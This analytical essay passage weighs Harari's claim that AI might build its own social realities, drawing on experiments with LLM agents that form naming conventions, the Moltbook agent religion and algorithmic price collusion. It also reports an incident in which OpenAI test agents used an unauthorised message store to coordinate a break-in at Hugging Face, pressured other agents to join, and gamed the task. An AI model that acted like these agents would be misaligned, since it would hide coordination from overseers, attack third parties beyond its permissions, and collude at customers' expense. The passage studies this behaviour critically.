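Another objection is that power would stay with the companies and states that own the systems. Ball (2024) makes a version of it in *Is now the most exciting point in human history?*, a review for The Spectator. Harari treats the massacres of Rohingya Muslims in Myanmar as an early case of killing in which non-human intelligence played a part, because Facebook's algorithms spread hatred against them. Ball replies that it was people at Facebook who refused to change the recommendation system or hire enough moderators. He is criticising Harari's account of AI in general and does not discuss inter-computer realities.

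Harari's own evidence partly supports Ball. Although an algorithm may have chosen which posts to promote, people at Facebook decided what to pay for. In 2016, Facebook introduced a programme in Myanmar that paid news channels for clicks and views, whether or not their stories were true. Legitimate news organisations ran six of the country's ten most popular websites on Facebook in 2015, two in 2017 and none in 2018.

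In 2026, Harari seemed to move closer to his critics. Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), a Slovenian interview, presents his view that people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. But he still thinks that owners could lose control of what they own. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) records him saying at a London event in October that "right now, we are still in control" but that wrong decisions could change this very quickly.

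He had given Gardels a historical reason for this fear. No Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. A dictator who relies on an AI for information might be in a similar position. The comparison shows that a ruler can have formal authority without real control. It is weaker as a prediction, because those generals and governors had their own ambitions and soldiers. An AI that merely carried out its owner's wishes too zealously would be a different kind of threat.

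Harari also doubts that owners could switch AI off. They could shut down one faulty model, he says, but not all the hospitals, schools and armies that had come to depend on AI. This is a good reason to expect that withdrawing AI would be disruptive. It does not show that AI would be in charge, because people could not easily switch off the electricity grid either, and the grid is not in charge of them.

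### How much rests on forecasts

Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, complains that the Milan talk has "more elegance than evidence". In it, Harari spoke of AI judges setting prison terms and AI theologians ruling on doctrine, and compared the spread of data to the ancient rise in oxygen that transformed life on Earth. Neely calls these speculations. Ball had similarly accused *Nexus* of building dystopias on "the flimsiest of foundations".

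Harari can reply that people have to prepare for some dangers before they are proven. He told Gardels that if you could anticipate everything a system would do, it would not be AI. That is a fair argument for flexible institutions, but it gives no reason to think any particular future is likely. His prediction about money is at least specific enough to test by 2036.

Neely accepts a narrower version of the argument that doesn't depend on a forecast. He argues that once an organisation connects a system's outputs to decisions, money and permissions, the system has institutional power, whether or not anyone calls it an agent. He wants boards to find out which decisions their systems can already trigger without a human signature, keep records of those decisions, and name a person with the authority to overrule them.

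## What groups of AI agents have been seen to create

Harari wrote *Nexus* before companies used large groups of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and can act through software. Since then, researchers have recorded groups of agents agreeing on names, dividing up work, posting about a religion and keeping prices high. These cases support Harari's claim only if what the agents made went on to govern their own behaviour, so a religious commandment that no agent follows would not count.

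### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether language models could agree on a name without anyone organising them. Each group consisted of copies of one model, usually 24. For each meeting, the researchers drew two agents at random, and each agent picked a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

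Each agent remembered only its last five meetings, including the letters both players had picked and the points it had earned. Its instructions described a two-player game and did not mention a group, so it had no reason to seek wider agreement. The researchers also shuffled the list of letters for every agent at every meeting so that the order could not decide the outcome.

The groups still settled on a single letter. At first most meetings failed, because agents rarely met the same partner twice. But agents tended to keep a letter after a match and drop it after a failure. In a version with only two letters, copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 that matched in their first meeting kept their letter 99.4% of the time, and those that failed switched 97.3% of the time. Once one letter had a lead, it produced more matches, so more agents kept it. Three of the four models reached agreement by the fifteenth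 round, while Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also converged, as did groups that chose from 26 letters.

Some letters won more often than others, even when tests of single agents' first choices showed no preference. When choosing between Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 with an empty memory picked M 50.8% of the time, too close to half to count as a bias. By the third meeting, they picked it 56.3% of the time. The model treated mirror-image memories differently. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. M therefore appeared in more successful meetings, which helped it become the convention.

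The researchers then took groups that had long agreed on one letter and introduced agents that always played the other. The share needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2. The 2% figure represents a single agent in a group of 48, where agents had a memory of only three meetings. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker of two letters without any such agents. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was 25%.

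The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also depends on which agents interact. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated up to 100,000 agents, using response patterns extracted from four models instead of the live models. In a network of 10,000 agents where a few had many contacts, the median share needed was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. A company that controlled the best-connected agents in a real network might therefore be able to change its conventions with only a small share of the agents.

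In this game, the agents did make something that governed their choices. Once a group settled on M, each agent picked M because its recent partners had done so, and an agent that picked Q would lose points. The result also goes further than the code Alice and Bob shared, because nobody retrained the models during the game. But people supplied the letters, the points and the pairings, and the winning letter had no effect outside the experiment.

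### A message board that nobody planned

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI formed conventions that nobody had set out to study. The company was testing how well they could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they left messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. Agents had first done this during training in May, when one left a note asking others for a missing file. In July, agents used such messages to organise a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

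OpenAI let three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine the records. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

The agents developed conventions for using the board. They began their messages with "zz" and used words such as HOLD, STOP, VETO and owner to avoid interfering with one another. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Other agents passed its assignments on, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received an assignment that traced back to it.

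These conventions changed what agents did. When one agent asked the rest to hold while it prepared its next step, another wrote in its reasoning that it needed to respect the hold and could wait for permission. An agent that wanted to email a dataset's owner asked the team for "CONSENT or VETO", and another agent rejected the idea. Some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer, in one case writing "please honor commit".

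Not all agents followed the conventions. One complained that others had ignored requests to pause, and some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and refused to join.

The agents also shared a false belief. Their task was to retrieve a hidden code, and they soon worked out how to produce it without solving the task as intended. But some had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the code. They called an agent that had already seen its code "poisoned", because they expected the program to disqualify it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so many agents that already had the right code kept working for days on a problem that did not exist.

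A hold was real as long as agents honoured it, but their agreement could not make the scoring program check their methods. The label "poisoned" was a mixed case. It rested on a mistake, but it affected how agents treated one another, since a recruiter could tell a poisoned agent that it had no score to lose. It is a small real example of what Harari fears from computers that label people, although here the agents labelled only one another and did so to find volunteers.

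Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read most of the records, and they warn that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was.

### Grinbaum's interpretation

Grinbaum (2026) argues in *The Hermon Moment* that the agents created a social entity, which he calls the Board to distinguish it from the message board they used. He uses the term "self-transcendence" to describe how a group produces an order that its members then face as an outside constraint. Queues and markets are similar, because they exist only through what individuals do but still limit what each individual can do.

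His best example is an agent that promised to take part in a risky experiment and wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective". It then tried to delay, but gave in when another agent reminded it of its commitment.

Grinbaum's title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which fallen angels bind themselves by an oath on Mount Hermon. The OpenAI records contain no such founding moment, but Grinbaum expects people to tell the story as if there had been one, because they cannot follow thousands of small exchanges. He does not claim that the Board was a person or had a moral right to be obeyed, and he does not discuss Harari.

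The promise, the delay and the reminder are in the record, but the idea that the agent recognised a duty is an interpretation. Grinbaum himself accepts that an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour. Training may be a simpler explanation. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams and believes the unauthorised messages grew out of this training. An agent that has learned to cooperate with teammates might obey a stranger's HOLD without treating it as a rule. One agent paused because it thought an action was unauthorised, then went ahead when another wrote GO and set a six-minute deadline, which looks more like obedience than respect for a shared rule.

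The rejected email fits Grinbaum's account better, because the agent that proposed it had asked its peers for permission and nobody had given any of them the authority to refuse. The experiment with letters may show a convention in the thin sense of mutually adjusted behaviour, but the board offers some evidence of the rights and duties that Searle thought institutions require. However, the agents had little time to show that such duties could last, because the runs of all the attack's main coordinators had ended by the morning of 12 July, and activity around the attack fell sharply.

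### The religion on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. The next day, an account announced that the "Church of Molt" was open and had 63 seats left for prophets. Agents were soon posting sermons and doctrinal disputes about Crustafarianism, a religion built around crustaceans and the shedding of shells. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, concluded that agents had spontaneously developed organised religion within three to five days. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) leaves open whether the religious language came from prompts, from coordination among agents or from both.

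People could tell their agents what to post, so Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. The software behind most agents woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours give about 1.4, although both sets average four hours. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign that an agent was running by itself and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

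Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. The account that founded the church of Crustafarianism posted irregularly. Crustafarianism's share of the content fell from 0.51% to 0.18% after a 44-hour shutdown that forced accounts to log in again.

These figures are rough, because an agent can post irregularly for technical reasons, and a person can write the instructions for one that posts at regular intervals. Li uses the shutdown to check the method, but reports in one place that human-influenced accounts returned first and in another that the automatic ones did. The result still makes it hard to claim that agents founded the religion without help.

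The religion also seems to have had little effect on the agents. Its supporters asked agents to install its software and recruit others, but according to *Mind Viruses* (2026), fewer than ten of the posts containing the installation instruction came from other agents. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied whether Moltbook's agents changed one another over time. The forum's average content quickly stabilized, but individual posts stayed as varied as before. Agents did not adapt to feedback or to the agents they talked to, and none gained lasting influence.

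That study assumes no people took part, which Li's findings contradict. But human involvement would only weaken Crustafarianism as an example of a reality that computers created. Moltbook had sermons and advertised seats for prophets, but these studies do not identify any duty, such as fasting, that agents kept as a result.

### High prices without an agreement

Harari makes forecasts about finance, where programs already act on one another's decisions. For instance, two sellers' pricing programs can keep prices high without exchanging messages. Suppose each firm earns $10 a day while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $15 that day, but its rival responds by cutting its own price, and both then earn $6 a day. Over ten days, the firm that cut its price first makes $69 instead of $100. A program that has learned how its rival reacts will therefore keep its price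 high.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of prices at competing firms in a simulated market. In each round, an agent saw earlier prices and its own sales and profits, read notes it had left for itself, and set a new price. The agents could not talk to each other and nobody told them to collude, but they still set prices above the competitive level. At the competitive level, neither firm can raise its profit for that round by changing its price alone. Prices were lower, though still above that level, when the researchers told the agents that undercutting a rival usually increases sales.

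Each agent kept to the high price because of what the other did or might do, much as agents had kept to the letter M. Unlike the letter, the high price could cost real customers money if firms used such agents. But the agents did not create a currency or a market, and the extra profit would go to the firms that owned them. The experiment therefore supports Harari's narrower argument, that machines can gain power within human institutions, more than his argument that they will build their own.

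### Whether agents only replay human culture

Language models learn from human writing, which includes accounts of conventions, churches and price wars, so the agents may have been acting out what they had read. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raise this objection to the experiment with letters in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that the game's rules made agreement almost automatic by favouring the last letter that had matched.

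*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) answers that, from each model's perspective, it was facing a single opponent. If each pair had kept its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. A memorised strategy of sticking with success also could not explain why a few committed agents could overturn a convention.

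Later network simulations further support the experimenters. When agents based on GPT-4o chose between "she" and "he", "she" won 95% of runs in groups of 1,000 where anyone could meet anyone, and every run in larger groups. When each agent had only four contacts, "he" won 71% of runs in groups of 1,000 and all of them in groups of 100,000. The agents' response patterns were the same in both kinds of network, so the models' training alone could not have determined the result. But such reversals were rare. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs in every network.

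Some of these outcomes can also arise without replay. In a 2020 study, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that pricing programs with no training on text could learn by trial and error to charge high prices and punish a rival's price cut. Alice and Bob also developed their code without human text. These results count against the idea that machines need human culture to coordinate, but they do not show where a language model's behaviour comes from.

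Barrie and Törnberg say they would be persuaded by an experiment that used a game so new that no model could have read about it, or that strictly controlled what the model had read. For example, researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on text without any discussion of coordination games or social conventions. If groups of each model formed conventions equally well, memories of such discussions could not explain the result.

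The message board is a harder case because its vocabulary came from people. Grinbaum concedes that the agents learned words such as "veto" and "commitment" in training, but argues that they organised these words into a social order of their own. People also inherit most of their institutions, so the agents' holds and vetoes can be real even though the words are borrowed, but the borrowing weakens the suggestion that machines are inventing something alien. Stronger evidence of that would be agents teaching newcomers a rule with no close human precedent and continuing to enforce it after its inventors had gone.
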